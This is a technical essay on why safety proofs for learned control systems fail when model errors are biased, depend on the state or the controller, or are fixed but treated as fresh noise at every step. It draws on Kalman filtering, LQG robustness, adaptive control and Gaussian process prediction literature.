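For B(x(0)) = 0.01, c = 0.00001 and N = 1,000, the certified probability is 2%. With L = 1 and an average error of up to δ = 0.001, the last term is 1, which brings the total to 1.02. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025), whose guarantees depend on upper bounds for the mean and covariance of the noise, calls a probability bound above 1 vacuous. To keep the loss here to one percentage point, the engineer would have to know the average next state to within 0.00001.

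A flatter barrier does little to avoid this loss. B must rise from 0.01 at the start to 1 at the unsafe set, so if the distance between them is D, its slope must be at least 0.99/D somewhere. The loss is then at least 0.99Nδ/D, where Nδ is the distance the bias would move the plant in N steps if no controller resisted it. The proof guarantees almost nothing once Nδ reaches D.

The formula is pessimistic for a loop with a strong pull toward the centre, because it adds up drift that the controller would correct. In the 0.95 loop, a bias of 0.001 moves the plant by only 0.02 in the long run. A vacuous bound therefore means that the proof has failed, but the machine may still be safe. Santoyo and colleagues' condition accounts for the pull and gives a tighter bound. Where the pull is strong enough relative to β, their bound is 1 − (1 − B(x(0)))(1 − β)^N. With β = c + Lδ = 0.00101, this reduces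 the bound from 1.02 to about 0.64, which is no longer vacuous but is still too high to be useful for safety.

*LUCID* works through a loop that shows the same gap. The loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k) starts anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 and must stay clear of ±0.9 for 15 steps. The tool certifies a 93.07% probability of safety. Its barrier is at most 0.006 on the starting set and at least 1 from 0.9 outward, so its slope must reach at least 2.5. Allowing for a bias of 0.01 therefore lowers the guarantee from this barrier by at least 37 percentage points, to 56% or less, even though that bias shifts x by at most 0.02.

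The same arithmetic applies to the optional safety margin in *LUCID*, a *robustness radius* that the user can set to protect against differences between the data and the plant's behaviour. The margin reduces the growth allowed per step by the product of the radius, a bound on the barrier's size, and a constant from the kernel. The final probability falls by that amount for every step of the horizon. The N in NLδ comes from the constant c in the barrier condition. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* describes conditions with this constant, under the name c-martingale, as an important tool for finite-time verification, so the weakness is common.

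The product Lδ is a worst case over all safe states. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, instead measure the loss on the running system. Their barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, and the loss at each step is the amount by which the observed value of h falls below the model's prediction, or zero if it doesn't. With h = 0.8 − |x| in the 0.95 loop, the constant error produces a loss of 0.05 at every step, while Gaussian noise produces no loss at about half the steps. The measurement is partly circular, because the safety margin chosen by the controller changes the control action and therefore the loss.

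### Subtracting the mean

If the bias really is constant, it can be corrected by measuring the average residual and adding it to the nominal model. The amount of data required is manageable. Suppose the residuals have a variance of 0.00001 around their mean. The average of 100,000 independent residuals then has a standard error of 0.00001, which is roughly the accuracy required in the 2% example. Collecting them at 500 steps per second takes 200 seconds of flight, or longer if successive residuals are correlated.

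But subtracting the mean only makes the residuals average to zero across the states in the data, while the proof needs the right mean at each state. In the earlier example of the pilot's recordings, the mean was already zero, so subtracting it would have changed nothing.

Cosner and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom walking along a path 1 metre wide, and planned its steps with a model that had only position and heading. They treated the mismatch between the model and the simulated robot, together with added random disturbances for uncertain terrain, as one independent random process. From 15 minutes of walking they estimated the mean of this process, which included a sideways error of 3.4 mm per step. Without correction, that error alone would carry the robot from the middle of the path to the edge in about 150 steps, so assuming a zero mean would have been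 a serious mistake.

The 15 minutes of data came from a controller that walked forward, turned to keep its heading and never commanded a sideways step. Cosner and colleagues then used the estimate in a safety controller designed to change those commands near the edge. In 50 simulated trials per controller, this one had the fewest and smallest violations of the three they compared. That is good evidence for the controller's performance, but the certified probability also requires the mean to be correct during sideways steps, which the data don't include. *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety* (2023) uses a mean and covariance that vary with the state, so both must be learned correctly at every state the loop visits.

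### Inflating the variance

The other common reply is to keep the mean at zero and assume more noise than the data show. In the 0.95 loop, raising the noise standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.104 raises the long-run standard deviation of x to 0.33. The three-standard-deviation region then reaches 1.0 and contains the whole path of the biased plant. An engineer who saw the recorded path stay inside that region would conclude that the model is cautious.

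Inflating the noise still gives the wrong probability. The model with inflated noise predicts that x is beyond 0.8 about 1.6% of the time in the long run, but the biased plant is beyond 0.8 at every step from the 32nd onward. If the constant error were 0.03 instead, the plant would settle at 0.6 and never violate the limit, and the same model would still give 1.6%. With a constant error and a fixed initial state, the true probability of a violation is either 0 or 1, so no variance that gives a value in between can match it.

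Inflating the assumed noise variance enough can make a barrier proof valid. For B(x) = x²/0.64, the variance has to cover the extra growth 1.9xm + m² caused by a bias m at the worst safe state. For a bias of 0.05, the variance must be about 0.079, or 31 times the measured mean square. The barrier condition then holds for the biased plant, but c rises to 0.12 and the bound passes 1 at the ninth step. For a bias of 0.001 on top of the original noise, increasing the variance by about 60% is enough. Choosing the increase requires a bound on the bias, and once the engineer has that bound, it is simpler to enter bias and noise separately.

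### Tuned process noise in Kalman filters

Engineers raised assumed noise to cover model error long before anyone did so in safety proofs for learned controllers. The practice comes from the *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that estimates a state from noisy measurements. At each step, the filter predicts the state with a model and then moves that prediction partway toward the new measurement. The fraction it moves, the *gain*, depends on the variance it computes for its own error. In the standard linear filter, this variance depends only on the model and the assumed noise levels, so a large actual error does not increase it.

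Anderson and Moore (1979) define *divergence* as the case where the computed error variance stays bounded while the actual error becomes very large relative to it, or grows without limit. In their example, the designer assumes that a quantity is constant and measures it repeatedly with noise of variance 1. The computed variance and the filter's gain both shrink toward zero as measurements accumulate. If the quantity actually drifts by a constant amount per step, the estimate falls steadily further behind. With a drift of 0.01 per step, the estimate is off by about 5 after 1,000 measurements, while the filter's computed standard deviation is 0.03.

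The first remedy on Anderson and Moore's list is to assume more process noise in the design. In the example, a process noise variance of 0.01 stops the gain from falling below about 0.095. The estimate then trails the true value by a steady 0.11, well within the computed standard deviation of 0.32. This works because the higher gain makes the filter give new measurements more weight, and the measurements correct the drift. In a safety proof for a fixed controller, a larger variance changes only the calculation, and the plant drifts as before.

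Even for filters, the guarantee is narrow. If the designer overstates the noise variances and the initial uncertainty, and everything else in the model is right, the actual error covariance is no larger than the computed one. For a bounded bias in a suitably stable filter, Anderson and Moore state only that the error stays bounded, so it can still exceed the computed value. They describe the reason for adding noise as a hope that it "may somehow make up for all the modeling errors", and report a pessimistic view of attempts to calculate how much to add. Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, likewise found that raising the process noise may or may not correct divergence.

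Filter designers can check the noise assumption while the filter runs. The differences between measurements and predictions should have zero mean, be uncorrelated over time and match the covariance that the filter computes. Anderson and Moore call a mismatch the prime indicator of divergence. The same test works on the residuals of a closed loop, if someone runs it under the conditions that the proof covers. With a bias of 0.01 in the 0.95 loop, the average of 100 residuals has a standard error of 0.005, so that average would typically be about two standard errors from zero.

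## What happens when the error depends on the state and the controller changes

A constant bias only shifts the point where a stable loop settles, but an error that grows with the state can make the loop unstable. Additive noise cannot do this in a linear loop with a fixed controller.

### Noise and the feedback factor

In the loop x(k+1) = ax(k) + w(k), the effect of each past disturbance is multiplied by a at every step, and the noise does not change a. If a lies between −1 and 1, larger noise makes the state wander further, but the state stays bounded if the noise is bounded, and two runs with the same noise and different starting points converge.

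An error proportional to the state, w(k) = δx(k), changes the loop's factor from a to a + δ, giving x(k+1) = (a + δ)x(k). With a = 0.95, an error of 0.04x slows the return to the resting point, while an error of 0.06x makes deviations grow by 1% per step. At a deviation of 1 cm, the 0.06x error is only 0.6 mm. Recorded data mostly come from near the resting point, where noise of 1 cm per step easily makes an error of that size hard to detect.

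### A model that fits only one controller

If the error also depends on the input, a change of controller can turn an apparently perfect model into a dangerous one. Suppose the plant and the nominal model are

plant: x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + 0.5u(k) + v(k)

model: x(k+1) = 1.0x(k) + 0.25u(k)

where v is true noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The model underestimates both the plant's tendency to run away and the strength of its motor. The residual is 0.2x + 0.25u + v.

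The engineer records data while the controller u = −0.8x is running. Under this controller the two errors cancel exactly, and the residual contains only v. The residual has mean zero at every state and no correlation with past residuals or inputs, so it passes the whiteness and independence tests even though the input's effect in the model is wrong by half. The engineer then switches to a gentler controller, u = −0.2x.

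| Controller | Next state in the model | Next state in the plant, without noise | Residual, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.8x | 0.8x | 0.8x | 0 |
| u = −0.2x | 0.95x | 1.10x | 0.15x |

With the new controller, the model and its noise are the same as for the hovering drone in the first example, where the certified risk of an accident was 0.014% over 100 steps from a start 10 cm too low. But in the plant, deviations grow by 10% per step. From that start, the drone reaches the ground after about 25 steps, and the noise typically changes this by only two or three steps. Even if the drone started exactly at the hovering height, it would typically leave the safe set after about 40 steps.

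*Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, a survey by Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), gives the general form of this example. Every model x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) with A − 0.8B = 0.8 fits the recorded data equally well. One of them is x(k+1) = 0.8x(k), in which the plant is stable by itself and the motor has no effect. Knowing the controller's gain does not help to choose between these models, and neither does further testing on the same data, because they all produce the same relation between input and output under a fixed, linear, noise-free controller.

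van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, draw the consequence for noise-free data: a controller comes with a guarantee only if it works for every plant that could have produced the data. In the example, a controller u = −gx gives the factor A − gB, which equals 0.8 + (0.8 − g)B. If B could be any number, this factor is sure to lie between −1 and 1 only for g = 0.8. The data therefore support a stability guarantee for just one gain, the one that was already running. Outside knowledge widens the choice. An engineer who knows that B lies between 0 and 0.5 can safely use any gain between 0.4 and 4.4.

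### Test signals in the input

To identify a linear plant with n states and m inputs from noise-free data, van Waarde and colleagues require the table of recorded states and inputs to have rank n + m, meaning no row is a linear combination of the others. The example needs rank 2, but the recorded input is always −0.8 times the state, so the rank is 1.

An independent test signal d(k) supplies the missing information. If the controller applies u = −0.8x + d during the recording, the residual becomes 0.25d + v, so the error in the motor's strength makes the residual correlate with the test signal. A test signal with a standard deviation of 0.02 moves the plant by about 1 cm per step. After 100 steps, the engineer can estimate the coefficient 0.25 with a standard error of 0.05. This gives B close to 0.5, and the relation A − 0.8B = 0.8 then gives A close to 1.2.

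The added signal causes extra motion during the test, raising the standard deviation of x from 1.7 to 2.4 cm. A signal a tenth as large disturbs the plant much less but needs 100 times as many steps for the same accuracy. The signal also has to be independent of the state, because adding a fixed multiple of x to the input would only change the gain from 0.8 to another value, and the rank would still be 1.

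Switching between two gains during the recording also works. Pelckmans (2010) shows in lecture slides that a first-order model then has a unique solution if and only if the two gains differ. With gains of 0.8 and 0.6, the plant in the example shrinks deviations to 0.8 and 0.9 of their size, respectively. Dividing this difference of 0.1 by the 0.2 difference in gain gives B = 0.5.

An engineer who already knows one of the two coefficients needs neither method. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) states that, in general, if the effect of the input is known, the recorded states alone need to have full rank, n.

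### How the controller changes the residual

In practice, model and plant usually differ in more than two coefficients, and a new controller also changes which of those differences matter. Gevers shows this with a noise-free example in *Connecting identification and robust control*. The plant is second-order and stable by itself, and the model is first-order. Gevers first fits the model to the plant's response to a slow oscillation plus a fast one a fifth as large. According to this model, a feedback gain of 4.5 should make the output settle at about 83% of the target one step after the target changes. The real loop takes longer to settle but is stable.

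Gevers then repeats the fit with this controller running and the same two oscillations as its reference signal. The feedback raises the ratio of fast to slow oscillation in the plant's input by a factor of 9.4, so the new model fits the fast motion better and the slow motion worse. The same design rule now gives a gain of 25.7, which makes the real loop's oscillations grow by about 34% per step. The plant did not change, and each model was the best first-order fit to its own data.

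Whether a model is good enough also depends on the controller. In *Identification for Control* (2005), Gevers compares a plant that returns to rest by itself, with a time constant of 1 second, to a model that doesn't. If the feedback gain is 100 and the target is 1, the plant settles at 0.99 and the model at 1. With a gain of 0.1, the plant settles at 0.09, while the model still settles at 1.

Gevers therefore recommends recording data under conditions close to those the new controller will create. In one simulated example, the loop was stable for gains up to 2.2. From 1,000 measurements, Gevers computed the largest gain that stabilised every model in a 95% confidence region. Over 100 repetitions, this gain averaged 1.36 when the data were recorded without a controller and 2.04 when they were recorded with a controller of gain 1. Random reference signals in the second case produced the same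 output variance as in the first. Engineers cannot know the new conditions exactly before recording, because the new controller depends on a model built from the data. They therefore alternate between recording and redesign, but these iterations do not always converge.

When the error depends on the state, a probability distribution fitted to residuals is specific to the controller that was running when the engineer recorded them. A certificate for another controller needs a separate argument that the distribution still applies.

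Optimisation makes such an argument harder. Suppose the engineer uses the flawed model from the two-controller example to minimise an objective, the sum of x² + Ru² over time, where R is the weight on control effort. At R = 1.25 the optimal gain is 0.8, where the model and plant agree. At R = 23.75 it is 0.2. Any R above about 5.6 gives a gain below 0.4, which makes the plant unstable. The low gain saves effort only in the model, where the plant stays where it is without control. More generally, a search through many controllers favours those for which the model underestimates the objective, and these can bring the plant into states where the model is badly wrong.

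An optimiser that includes the learned error can steer the plant away from states where that error is large. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning*, simulated a quadrotor whose nominal model omits air drag. The drag averaged 1.845 N on a standard smooth trajectory and 0.817 N on one that passed through the same waypoints in the same time but was chosen to keep the learned residual small. The drag law was the same on both flights, but a noise variance fitted to one would be wrong for the other.

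### When a learned residual transfers

Guo and colleagues also state that a residual learned in closed loop under one controller can generalise well to other controllers, provided that the residual depends only on the state and that the reference trajectory excites the plant sufficiently. They report that this held in their quadrotor tests as long as the neural network was not overly complicated.

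The first condition rules out the two-controller example, where the residual also depends on the input. If the model had the correct motor strength of 0.5, the residual would be 0.2x + v under any controller, and the engineer could estimate it from the old controller's data. The engineer could then add the function 0.2x to the nominal model and use it with a new controller. The variance of 0.2x could not be reused, because its standard deviation is about 3 mm under the old controller but grows without limit under u = −0.2x.

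For a real drone, the first condition is doubtful. Guo and colleagues list errors in the assumed mass and the dynamics of motors and propellers among the possible residuals. If the assumed mass is wrong, the model mispredicts the acceleration from a given thrust, so the error depends on the control input. Their network receives only velocity and attitude. If the controller always produces similar thrust at the same velocity and attitude, the network can learn the error, but another controller may apply a different thrust in the same state. Motor speeds are also a problem because they are states that the network doesn't receive.

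In simulation, the learned residual improved tracking with two quite different types of controller. On a real quadrotor, it reduced the error of velocity predictions by 33% on test data similar to the training data. The reduction was 18% on three more aggressive trajectories, with a mean speed of 2.7 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s. These results support using the residual for tracking, but a safety proof also needs a bound on the error that remains under the new controller, including in states that the training flights did not reach.

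### Doyle's counterexample

Controllers designed for Gaussian noise can be extremely sensitive to an error in the modeled effect of the input, even if they are optimal for the model. The standard design is the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator*, which estimates the state with a Kalman filter and multiplies the estimate by feedback gains that minimise the average of a quadratic cost.

If the controller measures every state exactly, the optimal feedback gains guarantee that the loop stays stable when the actuator is half as strong as assumed, or stronger by any factor. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there is no such guarantee when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

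The counterexample has two states, x₁ and x₂, whose rates of change are

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

The controller measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1. The disturbance w is Gaussian with intensity σ, and the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Doyle showed that the optimal feedback multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and that the filter corrects both estimates with a gain of d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, stability requires

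m < 1 + 1/(fd)

For q = σ = 1, an actuator that is 5.6% too strong or about 8% too weak makes the loop unstable. For q = σ = 100, 0.7% too strong is enough. Since f and d can be arbitrarily large, no fixed tolerance holds for all LQG regulators. Doyle adds that similar examples exist for plants that are stable by themselves, and that designers have to check each design's tolerance separately.

In this example, assuming more noise makes the problem worse. Raising σ from 1 to 10,000 with q = 1 reduces the tolerated excess from 5.6% to 0.23%, although Doyle notes that engineers had often regarded larger assumed noise as a way to make a design less sensitive. The effect depends on the direction of the noise. Here w pushes both states equally, whereas an actuator error acts only through u. Assuming noise that enters through u can restore much of the tolerance in this plant, and Doyle described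 adding certain fictitious noises to the filter design as a promising approach.

### Adaptive controllers and fast unmodeled dynamics

An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own gains during operation, but it may still fail to correct for a wrong model. By 1980, several adaptive algorithms had proofs of stability, all of which assumed that the designer knew the plant's *relative degree*, roughly the number of integrations between its input and output. Fast dynamics that the model omits usually increase this number.

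*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) simulated a case where this assumption is slightly wrong. The controller was designed for a plant with a single lag of 1 second, but the simulated plant also had a pair of well-damped motions that died out about 15 times as fast. This plant would be stable under any fixed feedback gain from 0 to about 17, and the adaptive controller's feedback gain started at 0.65.

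| Reference signal | Disturbance in the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3 | gain drifts, then unstable |

The algorithm changes each gain at a rate proportional to a measured signal times the tracking error. If both contain an oscillation at the same frequency, their product generally has a nonzero average, and the gain drifts steadily. At 16.1 radians per second, the response also lags by half a cycle, so the corrections reinforce the oscillation. With the disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output seemed to settle, but the feedback gain kept growing until the fast dynamics made the loop unstable.

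Rohrs and colleagues found that a smaller disturbance only delays this failure. The time until instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time. Disturbances alter the gains of this loop, so they can destabilise it, whereas they cannot destabilise a linear loop with fixed gains.

In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström traced the drift to a lack of excitation. A constant reference signal provides enough information to determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so they can drift along a curve of values that fit equally well, much like A and B in the two-controller example. Åström's remedies were to add test signals or to stop adapting when the data contain too little information. Rohrs and colleagues agreed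 that excitation can help, but it must be strong enough at low frequencies, and even then the loop may tolerate only an extremely small model error.

In an earlier version of the paper (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that these algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other methods unless the problem was removed. In the 1985 version, they accepted the use of the algorithms where a known stable backup controller or another safety net was available. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later proved robustness to unmodeled dynamics for linear plants whose states the controller can measure, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*. Their method uses *projection*, which prevents unlimited drift by keeping the adaptive gains within preset limits.

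## An error that is fixed but unknown, treated as a new draw at every step

The examples so far specified the errors in the model's coefficients, so we could calculate the closed loop's behavior. An engineer preparing a safety proof doesn't know these errors and has, at best, a rough idea of how large the model error could be and how quickly it changes with the state. A probability distribution can express that idea, as it did for the parcel's unknown weight, but many proofs and predictions then draw a new error from the distribution at every step.

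### A probability distribution for one fixed function

Suppose the nominal model of the hovering drone leaves out the ground effect. The missing force is a single fixed function of height. Before measuring it, an engineer could sketch a thousand plausible curves, some steep and some shallow, all fading with height. Picking one of these curves at random is a draw from a probability distribution over functions. A Gaussian process is also a distribution over functions, and a single draw from it fixes the force at every height at once.

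Goodwin, Gevers and Ninness (1992), in *Quantifying the Error in Estimated Transfer Functions*, applied this idea to unmodeled dynamics under the name *stochastic embedding*. They studied linear plants, whose behaviour follows from the *impulse response*, the effect of one unit of input on the output one step later, two steps later and so on. If η(j) is the model's error in the effect after j steps, the measured output is

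y(k) = model output + η(1)u(k−1) + η(2)u(k−2) + … + v(k)

where v(k) is noise. Each η(j) is a random variable with mean zero and variance αλ^j, with λ below 1 so that the errors fade at long delays. Earlier versions of the method required the engineer to supply α and λ. Goodwin and colleagues estimated both from the recording itself, by finding the values that make the data most probable. They then calculated how far the model could be wrong at each frequency. In a simulated test with 50 measurements of a plant with two lags, the calculated regions gave a good indication of the true errors. The method needs data recorded without feedback, because it assumes that the noise is independent of the input.

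In the equation, the noise v(k) changes with time k, but the errors η(1), η(2) and so on do not. Goodwin and colleagues explain that averaging over the model error means averaging over different imagined plants, and add that "for any given system we will have just one realization".

A single realization gives little information about the distribution it came from. In 800 simulated trials, each with a new random plant and 1,000 measurements, the estimates of the noise variance were typically within 5% of the true value. The estimates of α, whose true value was 1, had a standard deviation of 0.83. Strong noise accounts for part of this difference, but each trial also contained 1,000 draws of the noise and only one of the plant.

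### Random models and hard bounds

The main approach at the time used a *hard bound*, a limit that the model error never exceeds, such as |η(j)| ≤ αλ^j. Goodwin and colleagues objected that researchers who normally treat noise as random were switching to worst-case noise as soon as the model was imperfect. In a worst-case analysis, the noise can take its most extreme value at every step, which they considered unreasonable. They also argued that hard bounds must be wide enough to cover rare outliers, which makes the resulting limits on the model error far too large.

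Suppose the model has 30 errors η(j), each with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a hard bound of 0.03, and the input switches between −1 and 1. In the worst case, the errors add up to 0.9. If they are independent random variables, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.055, so three standard deviations is about 0.16.

Goodwin and colleagues also thought probability was a suitable way to describe unmodeled dynamics. These dynamics usually come from physics that is too complicated to describe exactly, so one can hope to capture only their average properties. In their view, engineers already do the same with measurement noise, using probability to describe an essentially deterministic process.

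There are also good reasons to use a hard bound. Robust control design starts from a nominal model and a set of possible errors, and its guarantee holds for the real plant if that plant is in the resulting set, however other plants would behave. A hard bound covers persistent errors, because the worst case includes an error that pushes in the same direction at every step, which is implausible for noise but possible for a fixed model error. The bound also doesn't require the errors η(j) to be independent. If the model omits a slow lag, neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign, and 30 errors of 0.01 with the same sign add up to 0.3, nearly twice the three-standard-deviation figure.

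Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, describe a current form of the hard-bound argument. Safety-critical machines must satisfy their constraints at all times, which is hard to ensure when propagating a full probability distribution. Some researchers therefore assume a limit on how large and irregular the unknown function can be, derive an error bound from that limit, and propagate sets of possible states instead. Scampicchio and colleagues note that the constants in such bounds are hard to determine and that the sets tend to become too large.

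Many supposedly hard bounds also come from a probability distribution. According to the same survey, engineers typically cut off a Gaussian at a high percentile and assume that the error never exceeds that value. Such a bound is no more certain than the Gaussian. Goodwin and colleagues note that hard bounds are a special case of their method, with a distribution that is zero outside a limited range.

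A safety proof can use either description, provided that the error stays the same from step to step. Stochastic embedding meets this condition as long as η is drawn once. *Model Error Modeling and Stochastic Embedding* (Ljung, Goodwin and colleagues, 2015) presents a later version that allows the error model to vary over time, which suits a plant that changes. The earlier Gaussian process recipe is mistaken because it uses the variance of a fixed error as the variance of w(k) in the proof.

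### One draw or many

A scalar loop shows the size of this mistake:

x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + θ + w(k)

Here w(k) is true noise and θ is an unknown offset, both with mean zero and variance 1. If θ is drawn anew at every step, it acts as additional noise. The long-run variance of x is then 2/0.0975, or 20.5, so the standard deviation is about 4.5. If θ is drawn once, x settles around 20θ, because a constant offset builds up. This contributes 400 to the variance and the noise contributes 10.3, so the standard deviation is about 20.3.

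| Steps from x = 0 | Standard deviation, θ redrawn at every step | Standard deviation, θ drawn once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 16.0 |
| Long run | 4.5 | 20.3 |

The two versions agree exactly after one step, so checking the spread of one-step predictions over many plants would not show which version is right. The figure of 20.3 is the spread across all possible plants, not the spread within any one of them. Each plant varies around its own centre with a standard deviation of only 3.2, and most of the 20.3 comes from not knowing where that centre is.

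This loop is one of four that Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) studied in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, simulating 20,000 trajectories of each. Two of the loops have an uncertain offset θ, drawn once in one loop and at every step in the other. The other two have an uncertain gain, 0.95 + θ instead of 0.95, with θ again drawn once or at every step. In both pairs, the trajectories spread much less when θ was redrawn at every step. Prediction methods that treat successive errors as independent gave the same small spread for both loops in a pair, so they greatly underestimated the uncertainty when θ was fixed.

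Redrawing an uncertain gain at every step can hide instability. Suppose θ has a standard deviation of 0.03. If it is redrawn at every step, the average of x² is multiplied by 0.9034 per step before noise is added, compared with 0.9025 for a gain of exactly 0.95. The long-run standard deviation of x is 3.2 in both cases, so the uncertainty seems to have almost no effect. If θ is drawn once and then fixed, about 5% of the possible plants have a gain above 1, and their deviations grow without limit.

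The four loops represent Gaussian processes with different *length scales*. The length scale is roughly the distance over which the unknown function changes appreciably. Hewing and colleagues used a length scale of 10 for the fixed offset because a function that changes this slowly gives nearly the same error wherever the plant goes. A length scale of 0.1 gives nearly unrelated errors at successive states, which is close to drawing a new error at every step. Most learned models are useful only because the function is smooth enough to predict between data points, and that smoothness also makes successive errors similar.

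### What the shortcut deletes

For a path of N steps, the covariance matrix of the errors has one row and one column for each step. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual errors, and the others measure how the errors at two different steps vary together. In a Gaussian process, the kernel gives all of these entries, but the shortcut treats the steps as independent and so sets every off-diagonal entry to zero. For a plant with several states, each entry is itself a small matrix, and the result is a *block-diagonal* covariance matrix.

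In the offset example, the combined error θ + w(k) has a variance of 2, and the covariance between any two different steps is 1. Over 100 steps, the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix add up to 200, and the other 9,900 entries add up to 9,900. If no controller corrects the errors, their sum has a standard deviation of about 100. A diagonal matrix, which omits the covariances between steps, gives a standard deviation of about 14.

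Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, also say that earlier work "incorrectly included an independence assumption" between successive states. They extend the analysis to continuous-time models and propose a piecewise linear approximation of the Gaussian process to reduce the problem.

### Ways to keep the error fixed

Hewing and colleagues describe two sampling methods. One draws the first state, adds it to the Gaussian process as if it were a new measurement, draws the second state from the updated process, and so on. If the simulated plant returns to an earlier state, the error there is consistent with its earlier value. The samples come from the exact distribution of paths, but the computing time grows with the cube of the number of steps.

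The other sampling method represents the unknown function as a weighted sum of simple functions, such as cosines. It draws the weights once and then simulates the resulting plant like an ordinary one. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In the four examples, ten or fewer simple functions were enough to give results almost indistinguishable from those of exact sampling. More complex problems typically need hundreds or a few thousand.

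The third method avoids sampling. It follows the average path, linearizes the dynamics around it, and keeps the full covariance matrix along that path. This was almost perfect for the uncertain offset but had significant errors for the uncertain gain. The average path heads toward zero, where an error of θx vanishes, so the gain soon stops having an effect in the linearized model. In the simulated loop, noise keeps pushing x away from zero, so the gain continues to matter. The method therefore misses the unstable plants, which matter most for safety.

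A barrier certificate can keep θ fixed by including it as an extra state that never changes. B(x, θ) must satisfy the growth condition for every possible θ, and the bound on the risk is the average of B(x(0), θ) over the distribution of θ, plus cN. For any θ that makes the plant certain to fail, B(x(0), θ) + cN is at least 1, so the bound is at least the total probability of such θ. This method adds one dimension to the state for each unknown number, or many for an unknown function.

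All these corrections assume that the real plant is a plausible draw from the chosen distribution. If the kernel describes a smoother function than the real one, keeping the error fixed does not help.

### How common the shortcut remains

*Model predictive control* plans several steps ahead, applies the first action, measures the new state and plans again. Scampicchio and colleagues found that when such a controller uses a Gaussian process, the main approach is to predict one step and feed the result back into the same model to predict the next. They warn that implicitly treating the steps as independent can "severely deteriorate" the estimated uncertainty. They also describe a standard method that explicitly treats the random part of the Gaussian process as process noise.

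Several methods avoid the assumption that the error is drawn anew at every step, mostly by sampling whole paths. One recent version simulates these paths in parallel and guarantees safety with a chosen probability, but only as the number of samples approaches infinity. Sampling also takes a lot of computation over long horizons.

Another option is to train a separate model for each number of steps ahead, so that no prediction depends on an earlier one. *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) compares this with repeated one-step prediction over eight steps. The separate models had a normalised squared error between 0.01 and 0.02 at every step. With repeated prediction, the error reached 0.72 for an angle and 0.81 for its rate of change. The independence assumption cannot explain the whole gap, because repeated prediction also passes errors in the mean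 from one step to the next. Separate models are harder to train, and their inputs grow with the horizon.

Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026), in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, treat model errors as independent across both steps and states. They simulated a chemical reactor that must stay within 2°C of its target temperature. Each of the ten states has its own Gaussian process, and the covariance matrix between states is diagonal. At every step, the predicted variance is the new model variance plus the variance passed on from the step before, with no term for the covariance between the two errors. The controller looks 12 steps ahead. If the reactor neither damped nor amplified errors, the same error repeated at all 12 steps would produce a deviation 12 times the one-step error, but the formula would give a standard deviation only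 √12, or about 3.5, times the one-step value.

The controller nevertheless did well. When maximising output, the version that ignored model uncertainty severely violated the limits in its first batch, while the version that required each limit to hold with 95% probability had no first-batch violations in any of the 20 simulations. Frequent measurement helps because the controller replans every 50 seconds and never relies on a long prediction. The results show that making some allowance for uncertainty is much better than making none, but they cannot confirm the 95% probability. Tan and colleagues let the controller exceed the limits at a penalty, which they acknowledge gives up the guarantee. The 20 simulations also used the same reactor and differed only in their measurement noise, so they are not 20 independent tests of the modeling approach.

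The barrier method of Pan and colleagues has the gap described earlier between single moments and whole flights, because their interval for the residual holds at a given moment, while their safety claim covers all times. In one step of the proof, they need the interval to hold at two moments, and they obtain 60% confidence by requiring 80% at each, which is valid however the two moments are related. But the controller runs 100 times a second, so a flight contains far more than two moments. In their simulations, they set the target for the residual at 60% at each moment. Without further assumptions, a 40% chance of failure at each of three moments leaves no guarantee that the interval holds at all three. The figure could stay at 60% if the same error caused every failure, but that would require an argument about how failures are related over time.

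Treating a fixed error as a new draw at every step sometimes does almost no harm. In *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019) surround the predicted path with a tube and bound the chance of leaving it. Let q be the probability that the path is outside the tube at one step, and p the probability that the unknown function maps any point in the tube to somewhere outside the tube at the next. Their bound for the next step is p(1 − q) + q. This ignores what the path so far has revealed about the function, and Hewing and colleagues list the work among those that assume independence. Without that assumption, the bound is p + q. For p = 1% and q = 5%, the two bounds are 5.95% and 6%.

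The difference is so small because p already covers the entire function within the tube, so there is no cancellation of errors between steps to overestimate. Polymenakos and colleagues do assume that the real plant is a draw from the Gaussian process, and their guarantee applies to each step separately. In a test with a simulated car in a valley, their 90% bounds contained 91.6% of 1,000 trajectories.

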